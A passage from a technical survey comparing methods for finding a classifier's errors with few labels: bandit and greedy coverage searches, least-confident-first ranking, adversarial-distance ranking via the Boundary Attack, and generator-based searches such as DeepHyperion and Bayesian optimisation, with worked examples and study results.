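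Here λ is the number of labels that the starting value counts for. With a starting value of 0.2 and λ = 5, three errors in five labels give (5 × 0.2 + 3)/(5 + 5) = 0.4, halfway between the starting value and the observed rate of 0.6.

The ten-input pool from the comparison of scores shows how the two factors interact. The first error in region A adds 5.4 to pool coverage, and the first in region B adds 3.6. If each region is one group with a starting chance of 0.1 and λ = 5, the expected gains are 0.54 in A and 0.36 in B, so the search begins in A. If the first prediction it checks is wrong, a second error in A would add nothing, so the search moves to B. If the prediction is right, the expected gain in A drops only to 0.45 and the search stays there. After three correct predictions in a row, the expected gain in A is 0.34 and the search moves to B.

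A bandit that counts errors would instead raise its estimate for A after an early success there and tend to choose more inputs from A.

Bansal and Weld tried two kinds of starting value, one that was the same for every input and one based on the classifier's confidence. The confidence-based version did better on all four data sets, so they used it in their other comparisons.

Their argument for greedy search rests on the diminishing returns of pool coverage. If a score has diminishing returns and never falls as picks are added, a classic theorem guarantees that taking the largest available gain at each step achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of the best score possible with the same number of picks.

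However, the theorem requires choosing the largest actual gain, which only someone who already knows which predictions are wrong can identify. A real searcher has to use expected gains, so the chosen prediction may turn out to be correct and add nothing, and this could happen with every label in the budget. Expected gains also don't have to diminish. If the first label in a group reveals an error, the estimated chance of error for the rest of the group rises from 0.1 to 0.25 in the example above. In a group whose inputs are less alike, a second check could then have a higher expected gain than the first.

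Bansal and Weld used the all-knowing version of the search as a benchmark. They ran both it and the bandit on their own reconstructions of the four data sets, with test sets of up to 5,000 inputs.

| Data set | Gain in pool coverage over the bandit | Share of the all-knowing search's coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Film sentences, objective or subjective | 24% | 63% |
| Film sentences, positive or negative | 43% | 59% |
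| Book reviews, classifier trained on electronics | 42% | 74% |
| Cats and dogs, no black cats in training | 46% | 48% |

The average share is 60.9%. The all-knowing score, which Bansal and Weld call an upper bound, also comes from a greedy search. By the theorem, the best possible set of errors could therefore score up to 1.6 times as much.

The gains over the bandit show little about which search is better in general. The bandit collects errors one by one without regard to coverage, and Bansal and Weld expected it to do badly on their measure. They also changed it to search k-means groups instead of readable descriptions, and to pick the input with the highest expected gain within a group instead of a random one. The second change improved its results.

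### Predicting errors with logistic regression

Maurer and Bennette estimate the chance of error without grouping inputs. Their search fits a logistic regression, a standard model that turns a weighted sum of features into a probability, to the inputs that the oracle has labelled so far. The features are the classifier's confidence c and the searcher's description of the input. The search refits the model after every label. Until the oracle has found at least one wrong and one right prediction, the search uses 1 − c as the chance of error.

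With groups, a label changes the estimates only for inputs in the same group, whereas with a regression, an error on one white animal can raise the estimated chance of an error for every white animal in the pool. However, the regression's estimate can only rise or only fall as a feature increases, so a regression on size can't represent a classifier that fails on medium-sized dogs but not on small or large ones. A fit to a few dozen labels may also be unstable when the description has many features.

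The search labels the input that gives the highest expected facility-location score. A correct prediction leaves that score unchanged, so the rule comes down to choosing the highest value of

estimated chance of error × (log(1/(1 − c)) + reduction in mean distance)

This has the same form as the rule for pool coverage, with a different reward. Suppose the regression estimates a 0.3 chance of error for each of two predictions, and an error on either would reduce the mean distance by 0.1. The prediction with confidence 0.9 scores 0.3 × (2.3 + 0.1) = 0.72, and the one with confidence 0.7 scores 0.3 × (1.2 + 0.1) = 0.39. The less confident prediction would need an estimated chance of error of about 0.55 to score the same as the other.

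Maurer and Bennette drew 1,000 random samples of 1,000 inputs from each of the four data sets and allowed each search 100 labels per sample. They used SDR, the ratio of errors found to errors expected, to compare their facility-location search with greedy coverage search, the bandit and least-confident-first. On both sets of film sentences, all four searches did about equally well. On the book reviews and the photographs, facility-location search typically had the highest SDR. Its median SDR on the photographs was 1.2 times that of coverage search and 1.6 times that of the bandit and of least-confident-first.

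The difference depended on where each classifier was overconfident. On the film sentences, overconfidence was greatest among predictions not far above the 0.65 threshold, where least-confident-first starts. On the reviews and the photographs, it was greatest at much higher confidences, which least-confident-first never reached. Even by the facility-location score, least-confident-first did slightly better on the objective and subjective sentences and equally well on the positive and negative ones. A user can't know in advance which case applies, and Maurer and Bennette argue for their search partly because it does reasonably well in every case.

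### The dispute over least-confident-first

Bansal and Weld reported that greedy coverage search achieved more pool coverage than least-confident-first on all four data sets. Maurer and Bennette measured pool coverage on the same data, taken from Bansal and Weld's repository, and found that least-confident-first achieved more on all four. They attributed this to the coverage formula, which gives generous credit for low-confidence errors, and also observed that least-confident-first found more errors.

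That explains how the simple rule can win but not why the two teams got opposite results. The set-ups differed in several ways:

- Bansal and Weld searched test sets of up to 5,000 inputs. Maurer and Bennette searched samples of 1,000 with 100 labels, enough to check a tenth of each sample.
- The summary table in the earlier paper gives averages without ranges. The later one gives medians and bands that contain 90% of 1,000 runs, so luck is an unlikely explanation for its result.
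- For the photographs, both teams trained a convolutional neural network, a kind of model that looks for local patterns in an image. The earlier network had two convolutional layers and the later one eight. This cannot explain the three text data sets, for which both teams used logistic regression on single words.

Neither paper gives the value of σ, which sets how far an error's coverage reaches, and a different σ might be enough to reverse the ranking. A small σ favours the rule that finds the most errors, and a larger one favours a search that spreads out. Both results could therefore be right for the σ that each team used. Running both searches over a range of σ values would settle this and would need no new labelling, because the data sets are public and already labelled.

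Dong, Zhang and Demartini (2020), in *A Region Selection Model to Identify Unknown Unknowns in Image Datasets*, also compared the searches on the photographs, again with no black cats in the training data. They counted the errors each search found instead of measuring coverage. Greedy coverage search and least-confident-first found about the same number, and both found more than the bandit.

| Comparison | Measure | Classifier for the photographs | Result |
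|---|---|---|---|
| Lakkaraju and colleagues | Errors minus labelling cost | Decision tree | Bandit ahead of least-confident-first |
| Bansal and Weld | Pool coverage | Network with two convolutional layers | Greedy coverage search first, bandit last |
| Maurer and Bennette | Pool coverage | Network with eight convolutional layers | Least-confident-first ahead of greedy coverage search |
| Dong and colleagues | Errors found | Small network on features from a large one | Greedy coverage search and least-confident-first level, bandit behind |

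The results in the first and last rows also conflict, even though both measures rank searches by the number of errors they find. The first measure does so because every label for a photograph cost the same in that experiment. The choice of classifier may partly explain the conflict. A decision tree sorts inputs into a limited number of "leaves" and gives every input in a leaf the same confidence, so least-confident-first has many ties and little information for breaking them.

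Dong and colleagues' own search found more errors than any of the others. It trains a surrogate model on the oracle's labels and checks the inputs on which the surrogate and the classifier disagree. The surrogate is ResNet50, a large network pretrained on ImageNet, which has many pictures of cats and dogs. In the first round, when there are no labels yet, the search sorts the pictures into two clusters by their ResNet50 features and checks those whose cluster doesn't match the classifier's label. It then retrains the surrogate on the oracle's labels and compares again.

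The surrogate starts with an advantage that makes this a different kind of test. If a user has a model that tells cats from dogs better than the classifier does, they can easily find errors by comparing the two, but it might be simpler to replace the classifier. A hospital testing a diagnostic tool is unlikely to have a better one.

The same experiments are more informative about what happens when the oracle makes mistakes. The three earlier searches were designed on the assumption that it makes none. When Dong and colleagues made 30% of the labels wrong, their search still identified about 320 errors, while greedy coverage search identified fewer than 200. They also tried asking several people about each picture, which meant they could check only a third as many pictures. With fewer than 100 queries, this made their search perform worse because the surrogate had too few correct examples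 to learn from.

These results make least-confident-first the baseline that a guided search should beat. It needs no features or tuning, and it matched or beat the alternatives in much of the testing. Its clear weakness is that it does poorly when the classifier is overconfident on inputs scored far above the threshold.

### Planted failures and small classifiers

All four comparisons use the same four data sets, three of which have planted failures. For the film sentences, Bansal and Weld trained a decision tree on the words and then removed all the training sentences in one of its leaves. A few conditions on words could therefore define the missing group, and the search also described its inputs by words. This made it very likely that the search would have the informative features that a guided search needs. But a guided search can also find failures that were not planted, since coverage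 search came closest to the all-knowing search on the book reviews, where nobody had chosen which inputs the classifier would get wrong.

The classifiers were small even for their time, mostly decision trees and regressions on word counts, and a small classifier with a gap in its training data makes many mistakes. This helps a guided search because it has little to learn from until it finds its first error. If only 1% of a better classifier's confident predictions were wrong, 50 random checks would find no error about 61% of the time. Until it finds an error, the bandit has only correct predictions to compare, so it moves between groups mainly according to how often it has sampled them. Both greedy searches rely on starting probabilities based on the classifier's confidence, much as least-confident-first does. The published experiments don't show how long it would take to find the first error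 with an accurate classifier, or whether the budget would run out first.

Another gap is that the three main studies used a low confidence threshold, which leaves a wide range of confidence values to rank by. Dong and colleagues varied the threshold for their own search and reported an accuracy of 81% at 0.65, 85% at 0.75, 68% at 0.85 and 40% at 0.95. The search was therefore least accurate for users who want to find only high-confidence errors.

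### Evidence from larger and newer models

Software-testing researchers have examined least-confident-first on much larger classifiers, as a way to order a whole test set so that the errors come early. Weiss and Tonella (2022), in *Simple Techniques Work Surprisingly Well for Neural Network Test Prioritization*, trained 32,200 models and found that ranking inputs by the model's confidence in its predicted class worked as well as DeepGini, a method that had outperformed more elaborate ones.

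Results were similar four years later. Li, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *When Ambiguity Meets Atypicality*, compared 23 existing methods and a new one on six classifiers, including a vision transformer for photographs and BERT models for text. Their score is higher when a method places the misclassified inputs earlier in the order. A random order scores about 50, and a score near 100 is possible only if the classifier makes very few errors. On unaltered test data, putting the inputs with the least confident predictions first scored between 77 and 91. Newer methods designed for this task did not consistently beat it or similar methods that also use only the classifier's probabilities.

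The rule did poorly on some altered data. It scored 55 on clothing images that were blurred, noisy or otherwise corrupted. It scored between 50 and 52, no better than chance, on three image sets in which half the inputs were adversarial, meaning altered to fool the classifier. On the other three data sets, including both text collections, it still scored at least 75 on adversarial inputs.

Li and colleagues' new method came first in 14 of their 18 tests and second in the other four. It treats a prediction as suspicious if another class is a close rival, or if the predicted class had few similar examples in training. But it requires the training data and the values inside the network, so someone who can only query the classifier cannot use it.

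These studies support least-confident-first for finding errors of any kind, but a ranking can score well at that while leaving the confident errors until last. *FAST* (2024) raises this objection and proposes a correction meant to rank more of the confident errors earlier. In the comparison by Li and colleagues, the corrected ranking scored lower than plain least-confident-first in 14 of 18 tests. That score counts all errors alike, so it doesn't show whether the correction moved more confident errors forward. The comparison also left out all three searches described above.

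Searches that learn from each answer have reappeared in the testing of large language models. Song, Ding and colleagues (2025), in *Discovering Knowledge Deficiencies of Language Models on Massive Knowledge Base*, looked for models' factual errors using a pool of 28.8 million Wikipedia paragraphs. Their search starts with 40 random paragraphs. A language model writes multiple-choice questions about each one, and the model under test answers them. If it gets more than half of a paragraph's questions wrong, the search retrieves the 50 most similar paragraphs, and it draws the next 40 from those retrieved. The search also drops starting points when the paragraphs they led to produce few errors.

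Across eight models, the error rate was 38% on questions produced by this search and 30% on those produced by AutoBencher, an earlier method. Song and colleagues also report finding 40.7 times as many errors as a second method, but that figure is less meaningful because it compares failed paragraphs with failed tasks. Tests with parts of the search removed indicated that retrieving similar paragraphs and dropping poor starting points both helped. This supports the assumption that errors cluster, even when nobody has planted them.

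In that study, however, the limit was on the cost of queries rather than on labels, because the model that wrote the questions also supplied the answers. Five students checked 1,000 of those answers against the paragraphs and found them all correct. *Evaluation-as-Search* (2026) also searches without human labels. It tests an assistant that answers questions about meetings, uses language models to judge the answers, and reports 2.5 times as many failures per question as random questioning. The search and the assistant both used models from the GPT-5.2 family, so the researchers checked their judges against judges from another developer to guard against a bias towards related models.

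*ProbeLLM* (2026) addresses how to value each error, on which the bandit and coverage search differ. Its objective rewards both the number of distinct kinds of failure and the amount of evidence for each kind. It splits a fixed number of questions between a broad search that varies the topic and a local search around a known failure. The researchers concede that the objective is hard to optimise directly and use it only to guide the design.

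*Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) addresses the step after a classifier's errors have been found. The true labels are already known, and an annotator says only whether an example belongs to a given group. The method was tested on online comments, using features from inside the language model Llama 3.1. For comments that readers had marked "disagree", the best set-up identified members of the group with 85.8% accuracy after 250 answers, about 2% of those available. Choosing the examples whose group membership was predicted with the least confidence worked better than choosing at random. Groups defined by an identity, such as "female" or "Christian", needed only a few hundred answers, while accuracy for some reaction-based groups, such as "sad", barely improved with fewer than 1,000. Failure regions may be easier to map when their examples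 share vocabulary.

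## Ranking inputs by how little change flips the prediction

Bandit and greedy searches have little to go on until the oracle finds a first error. In 2020, Bennette and colleagues proposed a ranking that needs no labels at all. They alter every input in the pool until the classifier changes its prediction, and measure how much change that took. Confident predictions usually take more change to flip than doubtful ones, so the search compares each input with others of similar confidence:

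adversarial distance = change needed to flip the prediction − change usually needed at that confidence

The oracle labels the inputs in order of adversarial distance, lowest first. Its answers do not affect the order.

For images, the change is the mean absolute difference between the original and altered pixels, so altering every pixel by 2 brightness levels counts the same as altering one pixel in 50 by 100 levels. The change usually needed is estimated with LOESS, which fits a smooth curve through scattered points without fixing its shape in advance.

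Suppose a classifier has labelled three photographs "cat":

| Photograph | Confidence | Change needed | Usual change at that confidence | Adversarial distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P | 0.70 | 0.9 | 1.0 | −0.1 |
| Q | 0.95 | 1.2 | 3.0 | −1.8 |
| R | 0.95 | 3.4 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

The search labels Q first, then P, then R. Q comes first because it flipped after less than half the change usually needed to flip a prediction at 0.95 confidence. Ranking by lowest confidence, or by smallest change alone, would put P first.

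For several data sets, the researchers fitted the curve to the logarithm of the change, which can affect the order. Without logarithms, no prediction at 0.70 can score below −1.0 in this example, because the change cannot be negative. This favours very confident predictions. With logarithms, the score depends on the ratio of the two changes, so Q scores log(1.2/3.0), or −0.9. A photograph at 0.70 that flipped after a change of 0.2 would score −1.6 and rank ahead of Q.

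### Altering an image

To find a small change that flips the label, Bennette and colleagues use the Boundary Attack, which Brendel and colleagues published in 2017. It starts with a version of the image so noisy that the classifier gives it a different label. It then moves this version toward the original in small random steps, keeping only steps after which the label still differs from the original's. The attack needs only the predicted label at each step, but the curve also needs the original confidences.

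A flip is any change in the predicted label, including one that corrects a mistake. Nobody checks whether the altered image still looks natural, because it is used only to measure how much change the flip takes. The oracle labels the original image instead.

*How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) proves that adding random noise and seeing how often the label changes, though simpler, is an inefficient way to find out how close an input lies to the boundary. A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels has about 150,000 values, and random noise spreads over all of them, so very little of it pushes towards the boundary. If the boundary is locally flat, noise 100 times as large as the smallest flipping change crosses it only about once in 20,000 tries.

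### Altering a row of numbers

The Boundary Attack is designed for images. In 2021, Bennette, Dufek and colleagues extended the method to tables of numbers, using a surrogate model to decide how to alter each input:

1. Generate 50,000 artificial inputs that cover the range of every feature, and ask the classifier for its confidence in the critical class on each. The sampling scheme, a Latin hypercube, divides each feature's range into 50,000 slices and puts one point in each slice.
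2. Train a neural network to predict those confidences. This network is the surrogate.
3. For each pool input, use the surrogate's gradient to see whether raising or lowering each feature would reduce the confidence. Move every feature one small step in that direction and query the real classifier. Repeat until its label changes.
4. Average the absolute changes over the features, then fit the curve and rank the inputs as for images.

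(Taken literally, the published version of the third step never leaves the starting point. It measures the loss against the surrogate's own output there, where the gradient is zero. Moving in whichever direction lowers the surrogate's confidence avoids this.)

The real classifier is used to check whether the label has flipped, so a poor surrogate cannot produce a false flip. A poor surrogate can still move the input along an indirect path, which overstates the change needed and makes a fragile prediction look robust. The features also need comparable scales, because a step of 0.1 is tiny for a patient's age in years but is a tenth of the full range for a blood test that runs from 0 to 1.

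### Why a fragile prediction might be wrong

Bennette and colleagues base their explanation on work by Ilyas and colleagues (2019), who showed that image classifiers use some features that predict a category well but have little to do with how people understand it. Small changes easily disrupt these features. If a confident prediction relies on such a feature, a small change should flip it, and the prediction is also more likely to be wrong. Blue sky may be one such feature. Stock and Cisse (2017) looked at images that needed little change to flip and found that a classifier confidently labelled street lights against a blue sky as traffic lights.

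The errors in the cat and dog study fit this account. The training set had no black cats, and the misclassified dogs mostly had light fur or stood against a light background. Bennette and colleagues ran LIME, a tool that estimates which patches of a picture most influenced a prediction. When LIME identified influential patches, the light ones mattered most for the answer "cat". In one picture, the classifier seemed to rely on a light-coloured hand. After a small alteration, it relied on the dog's dark nose and got the label right. These examples are suggestive, but LIME cannot establish that the light colouring made the predictions fragile.

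*Improving Calibration through the Relationship with Adversarial Robustness* (Qin, Wang and colleagues, 2020) tested the link between fragility and overconfidence on three standard image collections. It sorted the test images into ten equal groups by the size of the change needed to flip the prediction, then compared confidence with accuracy in each group. Confidence exceeded accuracy in every group, and the gap was generally wider for more fragile images. On ImageNet, however, the most fragile tenth was relatively well calibrated. This exception doesn't necessarily count against adversarial distance, which looks for inputs that are unusually fragile given their confidence. The most fragile tenth overall probably includes many predictions that already had low confidence.

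Wrong predictions also tend to have lower confidence than correct ones, so fragility might just be another measure of low confidence that takes more computation. In *RAT*, Yan and Weng (2025) found that the median correct prediction of one network took about five times as much change to flip as the median wrong one. They then tested how often each score ranks a random correct prediction above a random wrong one. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, the rate was 96% for the change needed and 94% for confidence, using the same network. On ImageNet, confidence did better, with 87% to 85%.

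Those figures compare fragility with confidence as alternatives, whereas adversarial distance uses fragility to supplement confidence. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) shows why the difference matters, using scores computed from an image's features inside the network. One design choice improved such scores by 5.6 percentage points when they were used alone, but by only about 0.2 points when they were combined with confidence, because confidence already contained most of the same information. This supports subtracting the change that confidence predicts before ranking. The paper's own score did help when combined with confidence, but it requires the training data and the network's internal values, so someone who can only query the classifier cannot use it. It helped least when confidence already ranked the errors well. Adversarial distance may have the same weakness, though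 the paper did not test it.

### When a correct prediction is fragile

A prediction can also be fragile because of how the picture looks. Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2023), in *Characterizing Data Point Vulnerability via Average-Case Robustness*, measured how often a classifier's prediction stays the same when random noise is added to the image. The least stable images tended to have neutral colours and an object that looked like its background. A grey cat on a grey carpet could therefore rank near the top of the search even if the classifier labels it correctly.

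Predictions can also be fragile for whole groups of inputs. In *Fairness Through Robustness*, Nanda, Dooley and colleagues (2020) examined networks that estimate a person's age group from a photograph. Among correct predictions, they found that those for black people and those for people aged 40 to 60 tended to lie closer to the boundary in every network they tested. A search of a pool containing these groups could use many labels on them without finding many errors. Limiting the search to one critical class removes differences between predicted classes but not those between groups within the class. If the groups are known, the user could fit a separate curve for each.

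Another weakness of this ranking is that the smallest change that flips a label may be one that no camera would produce. *Testing robustness of predictions of trained classifiers against naturally occurring perturbations* (2022) gives examples of inputs that lie equally far from the decision boundary but differ in how well their predictions withstand real variation, depending on whether the inputs naturally vary towards the boundary or along it.

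Research on predicting how well a network will do on new data suggests a remedy. *On margin-based generalization prediction in deep neural networks* (2024) finds that plain distances to the boundary usually do not predict this. *Input margins can predict generalization too* (2023) finds that the distances become much more predictive when the changes are confined to the data's principal components, the directions in which the data vary most. A searcher can compute these components from the pool. Neither paper addresses whether using them would also improve a ranking of individual inputs.

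### What the search found

Bennette and colleagues trained one convolutional network for each of three image data sets and corrected its confidences by temperature scaling. They drew 1,000 random pools of 2,000 images that the network had assigned to the critical class with confidence above 0.65, and allowed each search 50 labels. They compared this ranking with the bandit, greedy coverage search, least-confident-first and random checking.

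The study of tabular data used three support-vector machines (an older kind of classifier) and 100 random pools of 250 inputs, again with 50 labels per search. The rival searches included facility-location search instead of least-confident-first. Both studies compared the searches by SDR, the number of errors found divided by the number expected from the classifier's confidences.

| Data set | Source of the errors | Test accuracy | SDR of adversarial distance | SDR of rivals |
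|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cats and dogs | No black cats in training | 81% | About 4 after 20 labels, above 2 after 50 | Near 1 |
| Faces, male or female | Trained in colour, tested in grey | 81% | Highest | Nearly 2 |
| Footwear, shoe or not | Trained for too long | 94% | Highest | Near 1 |
| Film sentences, objective or subjective | Few objective sentences in training | 81% | Near 1 | Below 1 |
| Speech sounds, nasal or oral | Oral sounds in training limited by one feature | 81% | Near 2 | Mostly near 1 |
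| Yeast proteins, two classes | Training examples chosen by one feature | 74% | Highest | Above 1 |

Adversarial distance had the highest average SDR on all six. In the image study, it found more errors than random checking, and this comparison is the most informative because the two methods checked predictions of similar confidence. Least-confident-first and greedy coverage search found more errors in total, but mostly among less confident predictions, where the confidences already implied errors.

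On the faces, even random checking found nearly twice the expected errors, probably because a correction fitted to colour photographs no longer held for grey ones. On the film sentences, random checking found fewer errors than expected (an SDR below 1), so the classifier was somewhat underconfident on that pool, and adversarial distance found errors at more than the usual rate. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues, though, take the SDR near 1 as a sign that the classifier was well behaved for the class they searched.

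The tabular study lacks an important comparison with least-confident-first. On the speech sounds, the classifier was overconfident mainly at low confidences, which is where this simple rule starts, so the rule might have matched the SDR of 2.

The many runs make the averages precise for these classifiers, but they do not measure how much the results would vary between classifiers. All 1,000 cat and dog pools came from the same 12,500 test photographs and were used to test the same network. A new network trained on the same data might have different fragile predictions.

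### Whether the errors were varied

Bennette and colleagues also measured spread, the mean distance from the pool inputs to their nearest labelled input. All five searches scored about the same, even greedy coverage search, which is designed to range widely. The researchers concluded that the searches were probably not getting stuck in pockets of errors, and so doubted that rewarding diversity matters in practice.

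But spread describes the inputs checked, not the errors found. In the cat and dog results, adversarial distance sampled the pool about as widely as random checking, yet the errors it found were mostly pale dogs or dogs against pale backgrounds. These pictures may be far apart by the searcher's distance measure, which used the principal components of the pixels, because a dog's pose or position in the frame also affects those components. But the classifier's owner may learn of only one weakness from them.

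Measuring the distance to the nearest error instead would address the original worry, but it would favour whichever search found the most errors. A fair test would compare the searches after each had found the same number of errors, say ten.

### Costs and limits

Ranking by adversarial distance requires fewer labels but many more model queries. If the Boundary Attack took 1,000 queries per image, ranking 2,000 images would take two million. Bennette and colleagues limited the face data to 10,000 test images to keep the computation manageable. The number of queries may rule the method out if the classifier runs on someone else's server and the owner charges for each query or limits how many can be made.

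A rough estimate of the change may be enough to rank inputs. Yan and Weng compared several ways of computing it on CIFAR-10. A careful method ranked a correct prediction above a wrong one 96.3% of the time and processed 18 images per second. A crude approximation did so 95.7% of the time and processed 825 images per second. Both use gradients from inside the network, so a searcher without access to it would have to take them from a surrogate model, which would probably make them less accurate.

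For tabular data, the surrogate requires 50,000 queries before the search begins, plus one for every step of every alteration. Bennette, Dufek and colleagues expect the surrogate to work less well as the number of features grows. With two features, 50,000 points are as dense as a grid with 224 values per feature, but with ten features the grid would have only about three values per feature. Consistent with this, the surrogate for the film sentences, which had ten features, explained 86% of the variation in the classifier's confidence, while the other two explained 99%. For images or text, the researchers suggest training the surrogate on a large set of real unlabelled inputs instead. They used only numerical features, because it is unclear what a small change to a category such as blood type would be.

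The yield can fall quickly too. If the photographs checked in the cat and dog study had an average confidence of 0.9, an SDR of 4 after 20 labels would mean eight errors where the confidences implied two. If the SDR after 50 labels was 2.2, the total would be 11 errors, so the last 30 labels would have found only three, as many as the confidences implied. Nearly all the benefit would have come from the first 20 labels, or 1% of the pool. A small pool has fewer unusually fragile inputs, so the ranking is less useful there.

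Reviewers asked Bennette, Dufek and colleagues about classifiers hardened against small changes, but they did not have time to test any. Yan and Weng provide some indirect evidence. When they hardened a network by training it on altered images, the median change needed to flip a prediction rose almost fourfold for correct predictions and threefold for wrong ones. The change needed separated correct from wrong predictions about as well as before, and in a second network it did so better. Ranking by adversarial distance compares inputs within one classifier, so a general increase in distance would not by itself spoil it. But Yan and Weng hardened the networks only against very small changes, and they did not adjust for confidence.

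### Switching to a search that learns from labels

Both papers by Bennette and colleagues propose using adversarial distance to choose the first inputs to label, then switching to a search that predicts errors from the labels collected. Facility-location search, which predicts errors with logistic regression, suits the second stage well. On the speech sounds, it often took a while to find its first error, but it eventually also reached an SDR of about 2. Starting with the most fragile predictions could give the regression its first errors sooner.

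The researchers did not test the combination. Its first labels would all come from unusually fragile inputs, so a regression fitted to them might overestimate the chance of error elsewhere in the pool. The regression could learn how much fragility matters for the classifier under test if its features included adversarial distance and the first labels included a few randomly chosen inputs. The best time to switch also varies. On the cats and dogs it may have been after about 20 labels, but on the speech sounds the SDR of adversarial distance was still near 2 after 50.

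## Generating new inputs that the classifier gets wrong

A search of a pool can only find errors on inputs in the pool. If one photograph in 100,000 shows a small orange minivan in a snowy forest, a pool of 10,000 photographs has about a 10% chance of containing at least one. The classifier could get every such photograph wrong without anyone noticing. *Identification of Systematic Errors of Image Classifiers on Rare Subgroups* (Metzen, Hutmacher and colleagues, 2023) argues that errors are most likely on these rare inputs, because what is rare in the pool was probably rare in the training data too. Rare inputs can also become common, for instance when the classifier's owner starts selling in a colder country.

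A program can instead generate the missing inputs. In the ranking by adversarial distance, the oracle labelled the original image. The searches below test the classifier on the generated image, so someone has to know that image's true label.

### What the search needs

A generator-based search needs a description of inputs that a program can vary, a score for deciding which variations to pursue, and a source of true labels. Four kinds of description are common:

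- Pixel edits. A program brightens a real image, covers part of it or adds noise. This requires no special model, but the results stay close to images the searcher already has.
- Scene parameters. A simulator or drawing program turns a few numbers into an input, such as the curves of a handwritten digit. Few kinds of photograph have such a program.
- The internal coordinates of a generative model, which turns a list of numbers into a realistic image. The results can be far from any existing image, but people can seldom say what a single coordinate stands for.
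- Text prompts. A text-to-image model draws what the prompt describes. The prompt then doubles as a description of the failure, though some failures are hard to put into words.

A common score is the difference between two confidences:

score = highest confidence in any wrong class − confidence in the true class

The score is negative when the prediction is right and positive when it is wrong. A score just below 0 means the prediction was right but close to being wrong. Computing the score requires the classifier's confidence for every class. If the classifier returns only a label, the search cannot tell which correct predictions were close to being wrong.

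The score can also reward variety. *The Pursuit of Diversity* (Bartlett, Liem and Panichella, 2025) searched for starting conditions under which trained agents fail, such as layouts of parked cars that make a parking agent crash. Rewarding distance from the layouts already chosen, as well as the predicted chance of failure, yielded up to 40% more distinct failures for that agent and up to 83% more for a self-driving car. The failure predictor learned from the agents' training logs, which an outsider would not have, but the distance reward uses only the inputs.

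### Keeping the worst case in each cell of a grid

Evolutionary search makes small random changes to a set of inputs, keeps the changed versions that score best, and repeats. It tends to end up with many versions of one failure, because the descendants of the best input crowd out the others. Zohdinasab, Gambi and colleagues (2021), in *DeepHyperion*, avoid this by sorting the inputs into a grid of features and letting each input compete only with others in its cell. For a classifier of handwritten digits, the procedure is as follows:

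1. Choose two features that people can recognise and a program can measure, such as boldness (the number of light pixels, since the digits are white on black) and slant. Divide the range of each into intervals to form a grid.
2. Convert real images of one digit, say 5, into curves. Query the classifier on each and place it in its cell. If several fall in the same cell, keep the one with the highest score.
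3. Pick a filled cell at random, shift the curves of its digit slightly, draw the result and query the classifier.
4. Keep the new digit if its cell is empty or if it scores higher than the digit already there. Return to step 3 until time runs out.

(DeepHyperion uses the score above with its sign reversed and looks for the lowest value, which comes to the same thing.)

Suppose each cell spans 10 light pixels and 0.1 units of slant. A 5 with 87 light pixels and a slant of 0.34 goes into cell (8, 3). The classifier gives "5" a confidence of 0.70 and "6" a confidence of 0.25, so the score is −0.45. One change produces a bolder 5 with 93 light pixels and a score of −0.60. This score is worse, but the search keeps the digit because cell (9, 3) is empty. Another change produces a 5 that stays in cell (8, 3), with confidences of 0.40 for "5" and 0.55 for "6". Its score of 0.15 makes it a failure,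 and it replaces the original. The next change is equally likely to start from either cell. An ordinary evolutionary search would probably have dropped the bolder digit, along with any failures it might have led to.

Zohdinasab and colleagues tested a classifier with 99.8% accuracy, starting from 900 images of the digit 5 and running each tool 30 times, for an hour each time. DeepHyperion, using slant and boldness as its features, produced about 7,300 failures per run. DLFuzz, which edits pixels, produced 111, and DeepJanus, which, like DeepHyperion, alters curves, produced 43. Many of the 7,300 were probably near-copies, so the number of grid cells containing a failure is more informative. DeepHyperion found failures in over 250 more cells than the next best tool.

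To choose the features, three of the researchers described 630 digits by eye and then looked for measurements that agreed with their descriptions. The correlation was 0.90 for gaps in the stroke, 0.67 for boldness and 0.43 for slant. For smoothness it was only 0.05, so they dropped that feature. Similar measurements would be harder to find for photographs of dogs.

The finished grid can reveal failure regions. The researchers flagged a cell if more than 80% of the digits generated there were failures and the lower end of the confidence interval was above 65%. Thin digits leaning to the left formed one such region. With a 95% interval, a cell in which every digit failed would need at least eight digits to qualify. However, the digits in a cell often descend from one another, so eight failures may be slight variations of one. The percentage is also calculated from digits that the search generated,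 which may be unlike those that people write.

A more serious problem is that *DeepHyperion* does not report any check that the altered digits were still 5s. The score encourages the search to change the digit itself. If a 5 becomes a 6, the classifier confidently and correctly answers "6", and the search records a bigger failure than it would for a distorted 5. Some of the bold 5s may have changed into other digits, since the researchers mention that these were hard to recognise when part of the figure closed into a circle and could pass for a 6 or a 9.

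### Querying where failure is likely or unknown

Thousands of random changes are affordable when each query takes milliseconds. If each input requires a simulation lasting several minutes, it is worth choosing queries more carefully. Bayesian optimisation does this with a surrogate model, usually a Gaussian process, which fits a smooth curve to the scores so far and also estimates how uncertain the curve is at every point. The uncertainty is small near inputs already queried and grows with distance from them. The next query goes to the input with the highest

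index = estimated score + κ × uncertainty

where κ sets how much the search favours unexplored inputs. This is the same optimistic rule that the bandit search uses to choose groups.

Suppose a program can draw a white dog at any brightness from 0 to 1, and the score is the confidence in "cat" minus the confidence in "dog". The first two queries, at brightnesses 0.2 and 0.8, scored −0.8 and −0.2. Before any queries, the surrogate's estimate was −0.5 at every brightness, with an uncertainty of 0.4. In the surrogate, scores at two brightnesses a distance d apart have a correlation of e^(−d²/0.18). The table shows four candidates before and after the third query, with κ = 1.

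| Brightness | Estimate and uncertainty before | Index before | Estimate and uncertainty after | Index after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.0 | −0.77, 0.24 | −0.53 | −0.82, 0.24 | −0.58 |
| 0.6 | −0.36, 0.21 | −0.15 | −0.15, 0.15 | 0.00 |
| 0.9 | −0.19, 0.13 | −0.06 | −0.39, 0.03 | −0.36 |
| 1.0 | −0.23, 0.24 | 0.01 | −0.60, 0 | Already queried |

Brightness 0.9 has the highest estimate, but 1.0 has the highest index because the surrogate's estimate there is less certain. The search therefore queries 1.0 and gets a score of −0.6, which means the classifier confidently and correctly answers "dog". This raises the estimate at 0.6, because the score drops as brightness increases from 0.8 to 1.0, so a smooth curve probably peaks below 0.8. The search queries 0.6 next.

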